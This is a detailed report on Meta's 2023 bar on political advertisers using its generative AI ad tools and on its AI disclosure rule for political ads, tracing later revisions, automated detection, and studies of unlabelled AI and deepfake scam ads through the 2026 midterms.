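# Meta's 2023 bar on political advertisers using its generative AI ad tools, and its AI disclosure rule for political ads

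## What Meta barred in November 2023, and why

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, adopted two policies in November 2023 on generative AI (software that produces text, images, audio or video on request) in political advertising. On 6 November, a company spokesperson confirmed that Meta was barring political advertisers, along with advertisers in several regulated industries, from using its own new AI tools for making ads. Two days later, Meta announced that political advertisers worldwide would have to disclose certain realistic content made or altered by AI or other digital means.

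### Making an ad on Meta

Advertisers create, target and pay for ads on Facebook and Instagram in Ads Manager. They first create a campaign and choose its objective, such as sending people to a website. Within the campaign, they create an ad set, where they choose the audience, budget and schedule. Within the ad set, they create the ad itself, adding the picture or video and the words that users will see. They then preview the ad and turn it on. Agencies that place ads in bulk can take the same steps from their own software through the Marketing API, according to Meta's *Get Started with the Generative AI Features on Marketing API*.

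Meta requires anyone who creates a campaign through the Marketing API to state whether it belongs to a "special ad category", such as employment, even if the answer is "none". Political ads, which Meta calls "ads about social issues, elections or politics", carry more requirements. *Ads about Social Issues, Elections or Politics*, Meta's current policy, covers ads by or about candidates, parties and political figures, ads about any election or referendum (including plain appeals to vote), and ads about any social issue in the place where they run. A charity campaigning on immigration is therefore a political advertiser. In the countries that Meta designates, these advertisers must complete an authorisation process, and their ads must carry a "Paid for by" line naming whoever is responsible. Meta keeps political ads for seven years in the Ad Library, its public archive of ads.

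Advertisers use Meta's generative AI ad tools to make the ad itself. Meta introduced three of them on 4 October 2023, in *Generative AI features for ads coming to all advertisers* (2023). Background Generation puts new backdrops behind a product picture. Image Expansion changes a picture's proportions to fit both the Facebook feed and the tall screen of a Reel, Meta's short-video format. Text Variations writes several versions of the advertiser's own copy.

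The tools were modest. According to *Meta Limits Political Campaigns' Access To Its AI Ads Tools* (Rizwan, 2023), the backgrounds were mostly plain designs of colours and patterns, available only to advertisers using Meta's product-catalogue format, and the text tool offered at most six versions. In an example from Meta's developer guide, the text tool rewrote "Buy some cool LED TV at cheap price" as, among other versions, "Get LED TVs at affordable prices", with a sparkle emoji. The advertiser reviews the suggestions before the ad runs.

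Meta had first shown the tools, under the name AI Sandbox, at an event in New York on 11 May 2023, and TechTarget reported that a select group of advertisers would test them. AdExchanger's *Meta Is Rolling Out Its First Gen AI Tools For Ad Creative* named the advertising group Publicis as one of the testers. Retail TouchPoints' *Meta’s New Generative AI Features Now Available to Advertisers* reported that more advertisers would join from July. In October the tools moved into Ads Manager, and Meta promised to complete the global rollout in 2024. Half of the early testers who answered a Meta survey expected to save five or more hours a week. Meta also had reasons to hurry. Fortune (2023) pointed to slowing growth in its advertising revenue, competition from TikTok, and Apple's privacy changes, which had made ads on iPhones harder to target.

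### The decision of 6 November

The October announcement referred to "all advertisers" and named no exceptions. On Monday 6 November, Katie Paul of Reuters published *Meta to bar political advertisers from using generative AI ads tools*, in which a Meta spokesperson confirmed that political advertisers would not get the tools. The first version of the story said Meta had not yet disclosed the decision in its advertising standards. That night, Meta added a note to several of the help pages that explain the tools. An expanded version, *Exclusive-Meta bars political advertisers from using generative AI ads tools*, quoted the note and reported that Meta had added it after the first story appeared. On 7 November, a spokesperson also confirmed the bar to CNN, which credited Reuters with the story in *Meta prohibits generative AI tools for political ads* (2023).

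Meta's note shut out campaigns with three kinds of ads:

- ads for housing, employment or credit;
- ads about social issues, elections or politics;
- ads related to health, pharmaceuticals or financial services.

The first two lines match special ad categories that advertisers already had to declare, so Meta could use those declarations to identify which of those campaigns to exclude. The note, as Reuters quoted it, does not describe how Meta identified them.

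Meta gave one reason for all three groups, saying it wanted to "better understand potential risks and build the right safeguards" for AI in ads on sensitive topics in regulated industries. It gave no separate reason for elections, which it listed in the same sentence as mortgages and medicines.

The wording was also provisional. Meta wrote that it was continuing "to test" the tools and that the listed advertisers "aren't currently permitted" to use them. It set no date for a review and did not say which safeguards would be enough for it to lift the bar. Read literally, the note describes a staged release in which the riskiest customers wait, not a permanent commitment to keep generative AI out of political advertising.

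### What the bar reached

The bar applied only to Meta's own generative AI tools. For example, it would not apply if a state senate campaign used another company's image generator to make a picture of a boarded-up high street, to illustrate an opponent's record, and uploaded it to Ads Manager. If the campaign then used Meta's generative AI in Ads Manager to reword the caption, the bar would apply.

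So the bar blocked the less worrying use but didn't cover the more worrying one. Meta's other rules at the time did little to fill this gap. Reuters reported that Meta's advertising standards prohibited content that its fact-checking partners had debunked but had no rules specifically on AI. Meta also had a narrow ban on misleading AI-generated video in all posts, paid or not, with an exception for parody and satire. A still image of an invented street would fall outside the video ban, and the fact-checking rule would apply only after a fact-checker had debunked it. Meta announced the disclosure rule two days after the bar to address ads of this kind.

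The bar does not address a problem that Nick Clegg, then Meta's top policy executive, had himself described. Ahead of an AI safety summit in Britain that autumn, he urged governments and companies to pay special attention to election content "that moves from one platform to the other", which would include a picture generated in one company's product and published through another's.

Reuters described the tools as ones that lawmakers had warned could "turbo-charge" election misinformation. That warning is hard to reconcile with what the three tools did in 2023. A program that puts plain colours behind a catalogue photograph cannot make a deepfake, a realistic fake of a person doing or saying something they did not. CNN listed other affected features, including one that could suggest music or apply 3D animation to an uploaded image, but these could not make one either.

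The text tool is the more plausible source of trouble. When it rewrites a true claim about a candidate's voting record, a drug's side effects or the terms of a loan, Meta's software may produce a false one. Meta now tells developers that it gives no warranty for the accuracy of the generated text and that advertisers must check it. A bad rewrite may break the law in an ad for a loan or a medicine, while the worst outcome for a television set is a silly slogan. This would explain why Meta grouped politics with regulated industries, and it fits the stated reason better than the fear of deepfakes does, though Meta never explained its reasoning in detail.

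The bar still had some value as a precaution. Meta was planning more powerful tools, and excluding political advertisers at the start was easier than taking the tools away from them in the middle of the 2024 US election campaign.

### What other platforms chose

Google, the largest seller of digital ads, had launched similar image tools the week before. A Google spokesperson told Reuters that the company would keep politics out by blocking a list of "political keywords" as prompts. Meta instead barred political advertisers from using its tools, whatever they asked for. A party that wanted a picture of a sunrise over a wheat field might therefore get it from Google but not from Meta. However, Meta's bar works only if the company knows that a campaign is political. Google was also about to require a disclosure on election ads containing synthetic content that misleadingly showed real or realistic-looking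 people or events.

TikTok did not accept political ads. Early versions of the Reuters story wrongly said the same of Snap, the owner of Snapchat, and Reuters corrected the error in a refiled version. Snap did accept political ads, but B&T's *Meta Bans Political Advertisers From Using Generative AI Tools*, which used the corrected wording, reported that it blocked them in its AI chatbot. Rizwan added that Snapchat had human reviewers fact-check every political ad, including for misleading uses of AI. X, formerly Twitter, had no generative AI ad tools to restrict.

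Meta and Google were selling generative AI to ordinary businesses while withholding it from political advertisers. GZERO Media's *New rules for political ads* called this "drawing a line in the sand".

### How observers judged it

Reuters called the decision "one of the industry's most significant AI policy choices" to come to light. Technology companies had published little about the limits they would set on their new AI products, Reuters noted in the same story, so almost any firm rule would have stood out.

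Meyer (2023) took a harsher view in Fortune's technology newsletter. *Meta scrambles to stop political advertisers* contrasted the bar with the October promise of a new era for "all advertisers" and treated it as a sharp course correction. Meyer wondered why a company that constantly struggles with political disinformation had needed time to see that giving everyone a way to make convincing fakes would not help. The complaint about timing is fair at least as to when Meta disclosed the bar, which it published a month after the launch and only after a reporter had written about it. It is less clear whether Meta also made the decision late. The spokesperson quoted by CNN spoke of updated policies, which suggests a change of course, but the reports do not date the decision. Meyer's phrase "convincing fakes" also overstates what these tools could produce.

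The trade press immediately noticed that the bar did not cover third-party tools. Marketing Brew's *Meta restricts some AI use in political ads ahead of 2024 election* treated the bar and the disclosure rule as one package and told marketers they could still use outside AI tools, as long as they disclosed it in certain cases. Dan Lowden, the marketing chief of Blackbird.AI, which works with brands on their reputation, told the publication that the policy was "a good first step", but he worried that it left advertisers with much of the burden of working out what AI had made.

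Reuters, CNN, Fortune and Marketing Brew quoted no lawmaker or campaign consultant on Meta's decision to bar political advertisers from the tools. Politicians appear in the coverage only as background. CNN mentioned that a bipartisan group of US senators had introduced a bill in September to ban deepfakes from political ads, and that the Federal Election Commission, which enforces US campaign finance law, had begun a process in August that could lead to rules on AI. These first reports leave out the people who make ads for campaigns, whom the bar affected most directly, so they offer no evidence that campaigns minded losing the tools.

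### Whether the bar still stands

Meta repeated the exclusion on 7 May 2024, when it presented stronger tools that generate whole variations of an advertiser's image, including new scenery. It planned to add text prompts later. John Hegeman, Meta's head of monetization, told reporters that advertisers promoting political or social campaigns would not have access, according to Wright (2024) in *Meta launches new AI-generated image and text features for advertisers*. EMARKETER's *Meta is expanding access to AI-generated creative tools* also reported that political advertisers could not use the features. Neither report mentions the other barred categories.

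Meta named all of them again on 30 September 2024, when it opened the tools to agencies' own software. A footnote to the announcement, *Implementing Generative AI API Features for Ads Creative* (Rocha, 2024), listed financial services, pharmaceuticals and health, housing, employment and credit, and social issues, elections and politics, and added "certain countries". The wording was softer this time. Rocha wrote that advertisers in these groups "may not have immediate access to all generative AI features", which leaves open whether some of them already had some features. Rocha tied the restriction to Meta's usual approach to testing new products, which fits the provisional tone of the original note.

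The available documents for every barred category go up to that date. Meta has since changed related ad rules, but those changes don't settle whether the bar remains. In January 2025 it replaced the "credit" category with a broader one for financial products and services (Meta, *2025 Out-of-cycle changes*, 2025). On 6 October 2025 it stopped accepting political ads in the European Union, blaming the complexity and legal uncertainty of a new EU regulation on political advertising (Sours, *Prohibiting Ads About Social Issues, Elections or Politics*, 2025). Meta's current policy exempts only election authorities giving practical information about voting, so even if the bar remains, it has almost no ads to restrict in the EU.

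Meta's AI ad tools now do more than the three it offered in 2023. *Meta introduces new AI-powered tools at Ad Week 2026* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes an AI assistant that Meta is equipping to generate parts of an ad, adjust its targeting and change its budget. A campaign excluded from tools like these would lose much more than the ability to generate coloured backgrounds.

Meta's current pages do not show whether political advertisers can use any of this. The developer guide, which Meta updated in June 2026, explains the original three tools without naming a barred category. The political ads policy now requires advertisers to disclose certain content made with "third-party generative AI tools", but this wording is only weak evidence that Meta's own tools are still off limits to them. Meta may have left its own tools out of the requirement because it already knows when an advertiser has used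 them. According to its help page about AI labels, it labels ad images made or significantly edited with those tools.

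## The rule that political advertisers disclose AI-made content

The disclosure rule deals with political ads made with other companies' software, which Meta's bar on using its own generative AI ad tools did not affect. Meta announced the rule on 8 November 2023 in *Helping People Understand When AI Or Digital Methods Are Used*. It took effect worldwide on 11 January 2024, two days after Meta began letting advertisers add disclosures to ads that were already running.

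### What an advertiser must declare

The rule applies to political ads that contain a photorealistic image or video, or realistic-sounding audio. In its original form it covered material made or altered by AI "or other methods", which included ordinary editing software. Advertisers had to declare such material if it showed any of the following:

- a real person saying or doing something that he or she never said or did;
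- a realistic-looking person who does not exist, a realistic-looking event that never happened, or altered footage of an event that did happen;
- a realistic event that allegedly took place, where the material is not a true recording of it.

The last item covers reconstructions. If a witness describes an assault that nobody filmed and a campaign generates a video of it, the campaign must declare the video even if the witness is telling the truth.

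Meta exempted changes that are "inconsequential or immaterial" to the claim or issue in the ad, giving resizing, cropping, colour correction and sharpening as examples. *Meta Says AI Use Must be Disclosed*, a law firm's summary on Advertising Law Updates, also quotes the requirement that advertisers disclose even these edits if they are material to the ad's claim. Meta set out the exemption in its announcement, but neither the 2024 nor the 2026 wording of the policy includes it.

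### From the checkbox to the penalty

The advertiser makes the declaration by ticking a checkbox while setting up the ad, Social Media Today reported when the rule took effect. Meta then adds a notice to the ad and records the disclosure in the Ad Library. In 2024 the notice read "Digitally created", according to Kurek, Harper and colleagues (2024) in *Political Advertising on Social Media in the 2024 U.S. Election*, a Center for Democracy & Technology study of seven companies' policies. Klepper (2023) reported for the Associated Press in *Meta updates AI deepfake policy for political ads* that users would see the notice when they clicked on the ad.

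Meta rejects an ad if it determines that the advertiser did not make a required disclosure. Advertisers who repeatedly fail to disclose may face penalties, which the announcement does not specify.

*Updates to Political content policy (September 2023)* (2023) set out Google's disclosure rule two months before Meta's. Google requires advertisers to make a "clear and conspicuous" disclosure where users are likely to notice it. Meta only requires advertisers to tick a box and writes the notice itself, which is easier for them but leaves Meta to decide how visible the notice is. Meta's rule is broader, though, because it covers issue ads, which Google's definition of election ads does not include.

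The rule only requires advertisers to tick the disclosure box. A campaign could run a fake video of its opponent taking a bribe if it disclosed the video, though other Meta rules might still stop the ad. In 2023 Meta refused any ad that its fact-checking partners had rated False, Altered, Partly False or Missing Context, and "Altered" covered misleading edits of any kind. Kurek and colleagues list Meta among the platforms that prohibit false or misleading synthetic content in political ads. For the 2026 US midterm elections, however, Meta (2026) describes a system of Community Notes, in which users add context to misleading posts, and does not mention fact-checkers rating ads.

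The rule at first depended on advertisers to report themselves. Neil Potts, a Meta vice president for public policy, explained why to a US Senate forum on AI and elections on the day of the announcement. In *Statement of Neil Potts*, Potts (2023) said it was "not possible to detect automatically" whether photorealistic content was AI-generated, particularly when sophisticated actors had made it. A campaign that hid its use of AI risked little unless a user, a reviewer or a journalist noticed the fake.

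An advertiser risked even less late in a campaign because, as Social Media Today pointed out, a ban means little once the election is over. Meta partly addresses this by blocking new political ads in the last week of US campaigns. Clegg (2023) explained in *How Meta Is Planning for Elections in 2024* that there may not be time to contest new claims in the final days. But ads that have already run can continue, so a deceptive ad that first appears the day before the block can stay up until the election unless somebody catches it.

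### Three ads under the 2024 rule

In June 2023 the presidential campaign of Ron DeSantis, the governor of Florida, shared an attack ad with AI-generated images of Donald Trump, his rival for the Republican nomination, hugging Anthony Fauci, the infectious-disease expert. The ad came out before the rule existed, but it is a clear example of what Meta meant the rule to cover. If the campaign had bought space for it on Facebook after 11 January 2024, it would have had to disclose the images because they show a real person doing something he did not do. The ad could then have run with a notice reading "Digitally created", but the notice would not have identified which images were fake.

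A campaign can usually crop a photograph without disclosing it, for example to fit a picture of a rally on a phone screen. But if it crops out the crowd to support a claim that nobody came, the crop is material to the claim and the exemption no longer applies. The campaign would then have to judge whether it had "altered" footage of a real event. Meta's limit on the exemption implies that a crop can count as altering footage, though Meta gives no example.

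The rule covers only images, video and audio, so a campaign can have a chatbot write all of an ad's text, including invented statistics, without disclosing it. Meta's ban on political advertisers using its generative AI ad tools kept them from using its own text generator, but neither policy covers text from an outside chatbot. The disclosure rule clearly covers a cloned voice of a real politician, but it may not cover an invented narrator who is only heard, because it refers to a "realistic-looking" person who does not exist.

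### The 2026 wording

In 2026 Meta replaced the phrase "digitally created or altered" with "created or edited using third-party generative AI tools". The three kinds of depiction stayed the same. According to the change log on Meta's policy page, the same revision introduced automated detection, starting on 1 June 2026.

Read literally, the 2026 wording no longer covers conventional editing done without generative AI. If an editor spliced two photographs by hand to put a candidate beside a convicted fraudster, or slowed down a speech to make the speaker sound drunk, the campaign would have had to declare the result under the 2024 wording but not under the 2026 wording.

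Meta's other pages make it less certain that the company intended this. Its help page on AI labels tells political advertisers to disclose media "created or edited with AI", without limiting this to third-party tools. The British version of the page keeps the older phrase "digitally created or altered", but it may be out of date. The policy is more authoritative than either page, and in it Meta replaced the old wording with the new.

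### What automated detection adds

According to the June 2026 update to *Expanding GenAI Transparency for Meta's Ads Products* (Pavón, 2025), Meta detects third-party AI through "industry-standard signals", which are marks that software leaves in a file to record how it was made. One such standard is C2PA, which Meta also uses to identify AI content in organic posts. The third-party products Meta names include Photoshop and Dall-E, as quoted in *Meta adds updated disclosure tags for AI-generated ads* (Hutchinson, 2026). When Meta finds a signal in a political or commercial ad, it adds an AI info label without the advertiser having to do anything.

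Detection gives Meta a check that does not depend on the advertiser's honesty. It should work well on campaigns that forget to tick the disclosure box or misunderstand the rule. It will do less against deliberate deception, because Meta can find a signal only if the tool wrote one and the file still carries it. A campaign that wants to hide a fake can choose a tool that leaves no mark. Clegg (2024), in *Testimony of Nick Clegg*, acknowledged to a Senate committee that people who want to deceive "will look for ways around the safeguards".

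A signal also shows only that someone used AI, not that the scene is false. Meta ran into this problem with organic posts in May 2024, when it began applying a "Made with AI" label. Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback* reports that the label surprised many creators by appearing on content with minor AI edits, and that Meta then changed the wording to "AI info". The same label could appear on a political ad that uses a real photograph with a generated background and on one that shows a wholly invented riot.

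Detection therefore cannot replace the declaration, which depends on what the ad depicts, and Meta still requires both. The policy does not specify whether Meta will reject an ad when it detects undeclared AI content. Detection would at least give reviewers a reason to examine the ad.

The label is easy to miss because users have to open the three-dot menu on the ad and then the "About this ad" panel to see it. Before the change, Meta put a label beside the word "Sponsored" when its own tools had generated a photorealistic human. Meta states on its help page that a label will still sometimes appear there, but does not say when. Pavón explains the panel as a response to experts, advertisers and others who wanted one central place for information about an ad. The panel suits people who already want to investigate an ad, but it does not inform voters who scroll past.

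Since Meta withdrew from political advertising in the European Union in October 2025, the disclosure rule has applied to almost nothing there. The change log shows that Meta reworded the rule before adding the exception for election authorities.

### Organic posts and the Biden video

Meta has different rules for organic posts, which users publish without paying for distribution. When the disclosure rule took effect, Meta still banned misleading AI video in organic posts only if it made a person appear to say words they had not said. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, examined that policy in a case about President Joe Biden.

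The original footage, from October 2022, showed Biden placing an "I Voted" sticker above his adult granddaughter's chest, where she had told him to put it, and kissing her on the cheek. In May 2023 a Facebook user posted a seven-second version that looped the moment of contact, making Biden appear to touch her inappropriately. The caption called him a paedophile. Meta left the post up.

In February 2024 the Oversight Board upheld that decision because the editor had not used AI, the clip misrepresented what Biden did and not what he said, and the loop was too obvious to mislead the average user. But the Board called the policy "incoherent" and recommended that Meta extend it to cover audio as well as video, actions as well as speech, and every method of editing. The Board noted that most phones can edit video and that the results are not necessarily less misleading than AI fakes. It also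 advised Meta to label manipulated media that broke no other rule instead of removing it. According to Meta's *Labeling AI Content*, the company began labelling a wider range of organic content that May.

The disclosure rule for ads already did most of what the Board recommended. It would probably have required an advertiser who used the looped clip in a political ad in 2024 to disclose the alteration, because the clip altered footage of a real event, but the 2026 wording would not. Meta thus appears to have abandoned for ads the principle that the Board urged it to adopt for organic posts. The Board's argument is also a reason to oppose the revision, since a misleading loop misleads viewers just as much when it is made without AI.

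Meta's current rule for unpaid posts still refers to video and audio that someone "digitally created or altered", so in this respect it is now broader than the rule for ads. Users must label such material if it is realistic, and may face penalties if they do not. The rule also applies whatever the material depicts, including, for example, a realistic video of people walking around an outdoor market. But users do not have to label still images. The DeSantis campaign could therefore share its picture of Trump and Fauci in an unpaid post without a label, though Meta might detect the AI and add one. The campaign would have to disclose the use of AI if it ran the same picture as an ad.

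### A company rule or a law

On 5 October 2023, five weeks before Meta announced its rule, Senator Amy Klobuchar and Representative Yvette Clarke, both Democrats, wrote to the heads of Meta and X about AI-generated content in political ads (Office of Congresswoman Yvette Clarke, 2023). Fortune (2023) reported that Klobuchar called disclaimers "the bare minimum" and hoped the platforms would adopt them while Congress worked on a standard.

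GZERO Media thought Meta and Google were probably trying to get ahead of regulation. It also cited an Axios and Morning Consult poll in which 78% of Americans said political advertisers should have to disclose how they used AI. That would be a fuller disclosure than Meta's notice, which told users that content was digitally created but not how.

The main objection was that a company's promise cannot replace a law. Clarke said that Meta's rule and a watermarking tool Microsoft had announced the day before were a good start but not sufficient, Newsday reported. Klobuchar had already said in response to Google's rule that "we can't solely rely on voluntary commitments", according to her Senate office. Vince Lynch, who runs the AI company IV.AI, told the Associated Press that the public needed both regulation and company policies.

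I find no good reply to one part of this objection, which is that Meta can rewrite its rule whenever it likes, as it did in 2026. The rule also applies only on Meta's platforms, and Kurek and colleagues found that the wording of AI disclosures varied from one company to another. In its favour, the rule took effect about nine weeks after Meta announced it, and Congress has been far slower.

Two Senate bills from 2023 take different approaches from Meta's. The REAL Political Ads Act, which Klobuchar and two other Democrats introduced in May (U.S. Congress' *S. 1596* (2023)), would require a statement inside any political ad that used generative AI for images or video. The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, a bipartisan bill from September, would ban materially deceptive AI content about federal candidates and let those candidates seek damages in court (Akin Gump's *Senators Introduce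 Bipartisan Bill to Ban Deceptive AI-Generated Content in Elections* (2023)). A declaration like the one Meta accepts would not exempt an ad from that ban.

A third bill, from March 2024, came closer to Meta's approach. *Murkowski, Klobuchar Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Require Transparency in Political Ads* (Office of Senator Lisa Murkowski, 2024) describes a disclaimer requirement that, much like Meta's rule, exempts colour editing, cropping, resizing and other immaterial uses of AI.

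Klobuchar had said there was a "good chance" of a law before the end of 2023, but members of Congress were still introducing bills in 2026. In July, House Democrats proposed requiring a statement in ads with AI-generated images, audio or video (U.S. Congress' *AI Transparency in Elections Act*), and the Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Sen. Schiff, Rep. Khanna Reintroduce Landmark Bill* (2026) announced a bill against using AI to fraudulently misrepresent candidates.

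On 21 October 2026 Representative Shontel Brown introduced the Securing Elections from AI Deception Act, which would create a national label requirement, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The midterm elections were less than two weeks away, too soon for the bill to affect ads in that campaign. An earlier bill of the same name had 46 original cosponsors, covered federal, state and local elections, and gave enforcement to the Federal Trade Commission, according to the Benton Institute's *Rep Shontel Brown Introduces Legislation to Protect Elections from AI Deception*.

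## What studies of real ads and campaigns show

The studies published since 2024 used ads that researchers happened to find, scams they went looking for, and fake ads they submitted themselves. None had the totals needed to measure whether advertisers obey the disclosure rule, which are the number of political ads containing material the rule covers and the number of those that carried a disclosure. The studies also lacked the number of undisclosed ads Meta caught, which is needed to measure enforcement.

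### Why disclosed ads are hard to count

A team at New York University found disclosed ads hard to count, even though Meta records each disclosure in the Ad Library. The team was building the AI Political Archive, a collection of material made with AI for the 2024 US elections. Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta (2025) report in *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* that several months of work produced only 71 examples.

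Brennen and colleagues first sought examples through the American Association of Political Consultants, but consultants sent very few, perhaps because voters mostly dislike AI in political ads. Research assistants then went through the political ads in Meta's Ad Library and Google's equivalent by hand, looking for a small grey line that read "digitally created". The team also exported the ads to search them by keyword, but the exported data did not include the AI notice. They asked for a single yes-or-no column showing whether an ad used synthetic content, information Meta already collects.

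The archive shows that some advertisers obeyed the rule, including county and state campaigns that disclosed their use of digital creation tools in video ads on Meta. But it cannot show how many advertisers failed to disclose, because a search for the notice finds only those who did. Many of the other examples had already made national news, and some had nothing to do with Meta, such as a robocall that imitated President Biden's voice.

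Other trackers had the same problem. Three that the team looked at had fewer than 100 examples each, and a Purdue University group that also counted posts by ordinary users had just under 500, going back to 2017. Brennen and colleagues concluded that calling 2024 "the AI election that wasn't" was as rash as predicting a catastrophe had been.

### Meta's under-1% figure

Writing for Meta, Clegg (2024) was more confident, saying in *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024’s Global Elections* that the feared wave of deepfakes and AI disinformation had not materialised in a significant way. His main statistic was that AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of all fact-checked misinformation during the year's major elections, including those in the United States, India and the European Union.

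Meta's figure is some evidence that AI was a small part of the misinformation problem in 2024, at least in the content fact-checkers saw, but it doesn't measure compliance with the disclosure rule. Suppose that 1,000 political ads needed a disclosure and none had one. If fact-checkers never looked at those ads, or rated a few of them among a much larger number of other false posts, the figure would still be under 1%. The figure also doesn't separate ads from organic posts. Fact-checkers rate whether content is misleading, whereas the disclosure rule also covers truthful reconstructions.

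Clegg mentioned the disclosure rule in the same post but gave no count of the ads that advertisers had disclosed or that Meta had rejected for lack of a disclosure. Those counts would be much better evidence of whether the rule worked.

### Unlabelled images from European parties

In Europe, the Digital Forensic Research Lab examined Identity and Democracy, a far-right coalition of parties, and identified dozens of AI-generated items, only one of which had a label (*Far-right parties employed generative AI ahead of European Parliament elections*, 2024). The coalition had used the image generators Midjourney and Stable Diffusion since at least autumn 2023. In April 2024, it signed a voluntary code that allowed AI-generated content only with a clear label.

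Most of these were unpaid posts, but the coalition's French Facebook page also ran sponsored ads containing AI-generated images. One video ad combined nine such images, showing migrants, protests and explosions, and reached 29,406 people on Facebook and Instagram. It first appeared in October 2023, before the disclosure rule existed, and DFRLab does not date the other ads. This shows that a party was paying to spread such images on Meta's platforms, but not that it broke the disclosure rule.

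Ekō, a group that campaigns on corporate accountability, collected 23 ads aimed at German voters before the 2024 European elections. Regional groups and politicians of the far-right AfD paid for most of them. The ads had over 470,000 impressions. According to Ekō, some appeared to contain unlabeled AI-generated images and so may have broken Meta's new rule. This finding is tentative because an outsider can rarely prove how someone made a picture.

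In *Artificial Elections*, Romano, Schueler and colleagues (2024) checked the official accounts of 38 French parties and coalitions between 1 May and 28 June 2024. Three investigators assessed each suspicious image, and they counted it only if three software tools also indicated manipulation. They found 51 posts with such images on Facebook, Instagram and X, 33 of them from one party, Reconquête. Neither the parties nor the platforms had labelled any of them.

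These were organic posts, mostly still images, which Meta's current rules do not require users to label. They are relevant to ads because Meta did not identify the images on its own either. AI Forensics repeated the exercise for the French municipal elections of 2026. *Artificial Elections 2.0* (2026) reports that most AI content from parties was still unlabelled, even where it carried watermarks such as Google's invisible SynthID. That is a bad sign for automated detection, which depends on platforms reading such marks, though the report came out two months before Meta introduced detection for political ads.

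### Deepfakes among the scam ads

The best-documented breaches of the disclosure rule come from swindlers, whose ads count as political because they invoke politicians and government programmes.

In 2024, the non-profit newsroom ProPublica and Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism identified eight networks that had spent just over $25 million on more than 160,000 ads across over 340 Facebook pages. Meta had shown the ads nearly 900 million times. The reporters found the networks by searching the Ad Library for words such as "stimulus", "subsidy" and "burial", then using the payment disclaimers to link pages to one another.

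Some of the ads used AI. The hacked page of Adam Klotz, a Fox News weather forecaster, ran more than 300 ads with the same offer of free money. Some used an AI-generated imitation of Donald Trump's voice to promise $6,400, and others used an imitation of Biden's. The ads began in December 2023, and the page was still promising easy money in October 2024, so many probably ran while the disclosure rule was in force. The rule covers such imitations, and ProPublica lists the undisclosed use of deepfakes among the networks' tactics.

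AI was one of many tactics. More than 30,000 ads made false claims about subsidies or free health insurance, thousands misused state and county seals, and more than 13,000 used divisive rhetoric or false claims to sell Trump merchandise. ProPublica did not count the ads that contained AI, so the 160,000 figure is not a count of deepfakes.

The same caution applies to the investigation's enforcement figure. In the largest network, Meta had stopped just over 7,000 of more than 110,000 ads, or about 6%. The figure covers every kind of violation over nearly five years, and may be too low because the Ad Library does not mark individual ads as removed when Meta acts against a whole page. Meta told ProPublica that it had already disabled a large portion of the pages. By the reporters' count, it had acted against fewer than half before they contacted the company.

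A year later, the Tech Transparency Project, a research group that had shared data with ProPublica, downloaded data on Meta's top political spenders for four periods ending on 1 July 2025. It classed an advertiser as a scam if it met at least two of five criteria, such as offering a benefit that fact-checkers had identified as fake. Its report, *Broken Promises*, lists 63 such advertisers, which had run more than 150,600 political ads and spent $49 million. The total may overlap with ProPublica's, since some of the advertisers matched a network that the group had exposed in 2024.

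Only some of the ads used deepfakes, while others offered a "free" tumbler or hat but signed buyers up for monthly charges. The clearest breach of the disclosure rule came from Relief Eligibility Center. In spring 2025 it ran a video of Trump in the White House Rose Garden, altered so that he appeared to promise every American $5,000. It spent at most $3,000 on the ad, aimed it at people over 65, and reached an estimated one million users. The researchers found no AI disclosure in the ad or its disclaimer.

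Meta removed this ad at some point, but for violating its policy against deceptive business practices, not the disclosure rule. Meta had removed ads from all 63 advertisers within the previous year, yet 30 of them were still advertising at the end of September 2025. Six accounts each spent more than $1 million before Meta disabled them or they disappeared.

The scammers predictably did not disclose their deepfakes, since a "digitally created" notice would have exposed the fraud. The cases show that Meta's authorisation process for political advertisers, which requires identity documents, did not keep these scammers out, and that Meta approved faked videos of the country's best-known politicians. They provide little evidence about how candidates and parties behave.

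Some political ads on Meta would have been dishonest even if every advertiser had followed its AI rules. For *Social media platforms fall short on enforcing ads policies*, Read and Mahoney (2024) searched six months of Meta ads for false claims about election integrity. They found, for example, that the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, had spent about $164,000 on more than 300 ads promoting claims of election fraud. An advertiser can make such claims in plain text, which the disclosure rule does not cover.

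### Submitting fake ads to Meta's review

Ekō, working with India Civil Watch International, tested Meta's ad review during India's general election. Between 8 and 13 May 2024, its researchers submitted 22 ads in five languages, each with an image made with Stable Diffusion, Midjourney or Dall-E. The images included a person burning a voting machine and crowds of migrants at the border. The texts were extreme, and some called for violence against Muslims or the execution of an opposition politician. The researchers withdrew every ad before publication.

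Ekō's *As India election underway* (2024) reports that Meta approved 14 of the 22 ads within a day. Meta rejected five for hate speech or incitement and three because they might be political ads from an unauthorised account. It didn't reject any for undeclared AI or put an AI label on any it approved. After one rejection, the researchers changed a few words or generated a new image, and Meta approved the revised ad in under 12 hours.

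Ekō concluded that Meta could not detect or label AI content in political ads. The result supports this, but Ekō did not dwell on how its choice of accounts complicates the test. It used new dummy accounts outside India that were not authorised to run political ads. Because the disclosure rule applies only to political ads, Meta first had to recognise that an ad about voting machines or an opposition party was political. It appears to have done so in only three cases. For most of the ads, enforcement failed at this step, before the use of AI became relevant, and a dishonest advertiser could presumably avoid the disclosure rule in the same way.

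The test also had no comparison group of similar ads with ordinary photographs, so it cannot show that AI images made approval easier. It took place two years before Meta began automated detection. Meta now names Dall-E among the products whose images it can recognise, so it might treat Dall-E images differently today. In its reply, Meta asked for details of the ads and restated its policies, including the disclosure rule.

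### AI ads in the 2026 midterms

Researchers found far more AI-made political ads in the 2026 US midterm campaign than in 2024. In May, the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, reported that at least $19.7 million had been spent on the 2026 ads (*Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*, 2026). By early September, it had identified 164 ads and just under $80 million in spending (*Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026). In October, Travis Ridout, one of the project's directors, estimated that there were more than 200 ads and that spending exceeded $100 million (Dale Leal, *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*, El País, 2026). That is about 1% of all campaign ad spending, which the tracking firm AdImpact estimated at more than $10 billion.

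The project finds these ads through news reports, AdImpact's records, on-screen disclaimers and its own coders, then checks the doubtful ones. It calls its totals an undercount. Part of the growth may also come from a wider search. In May the coders watched for deepfakes, and by September they were watching for other AI visuals too.

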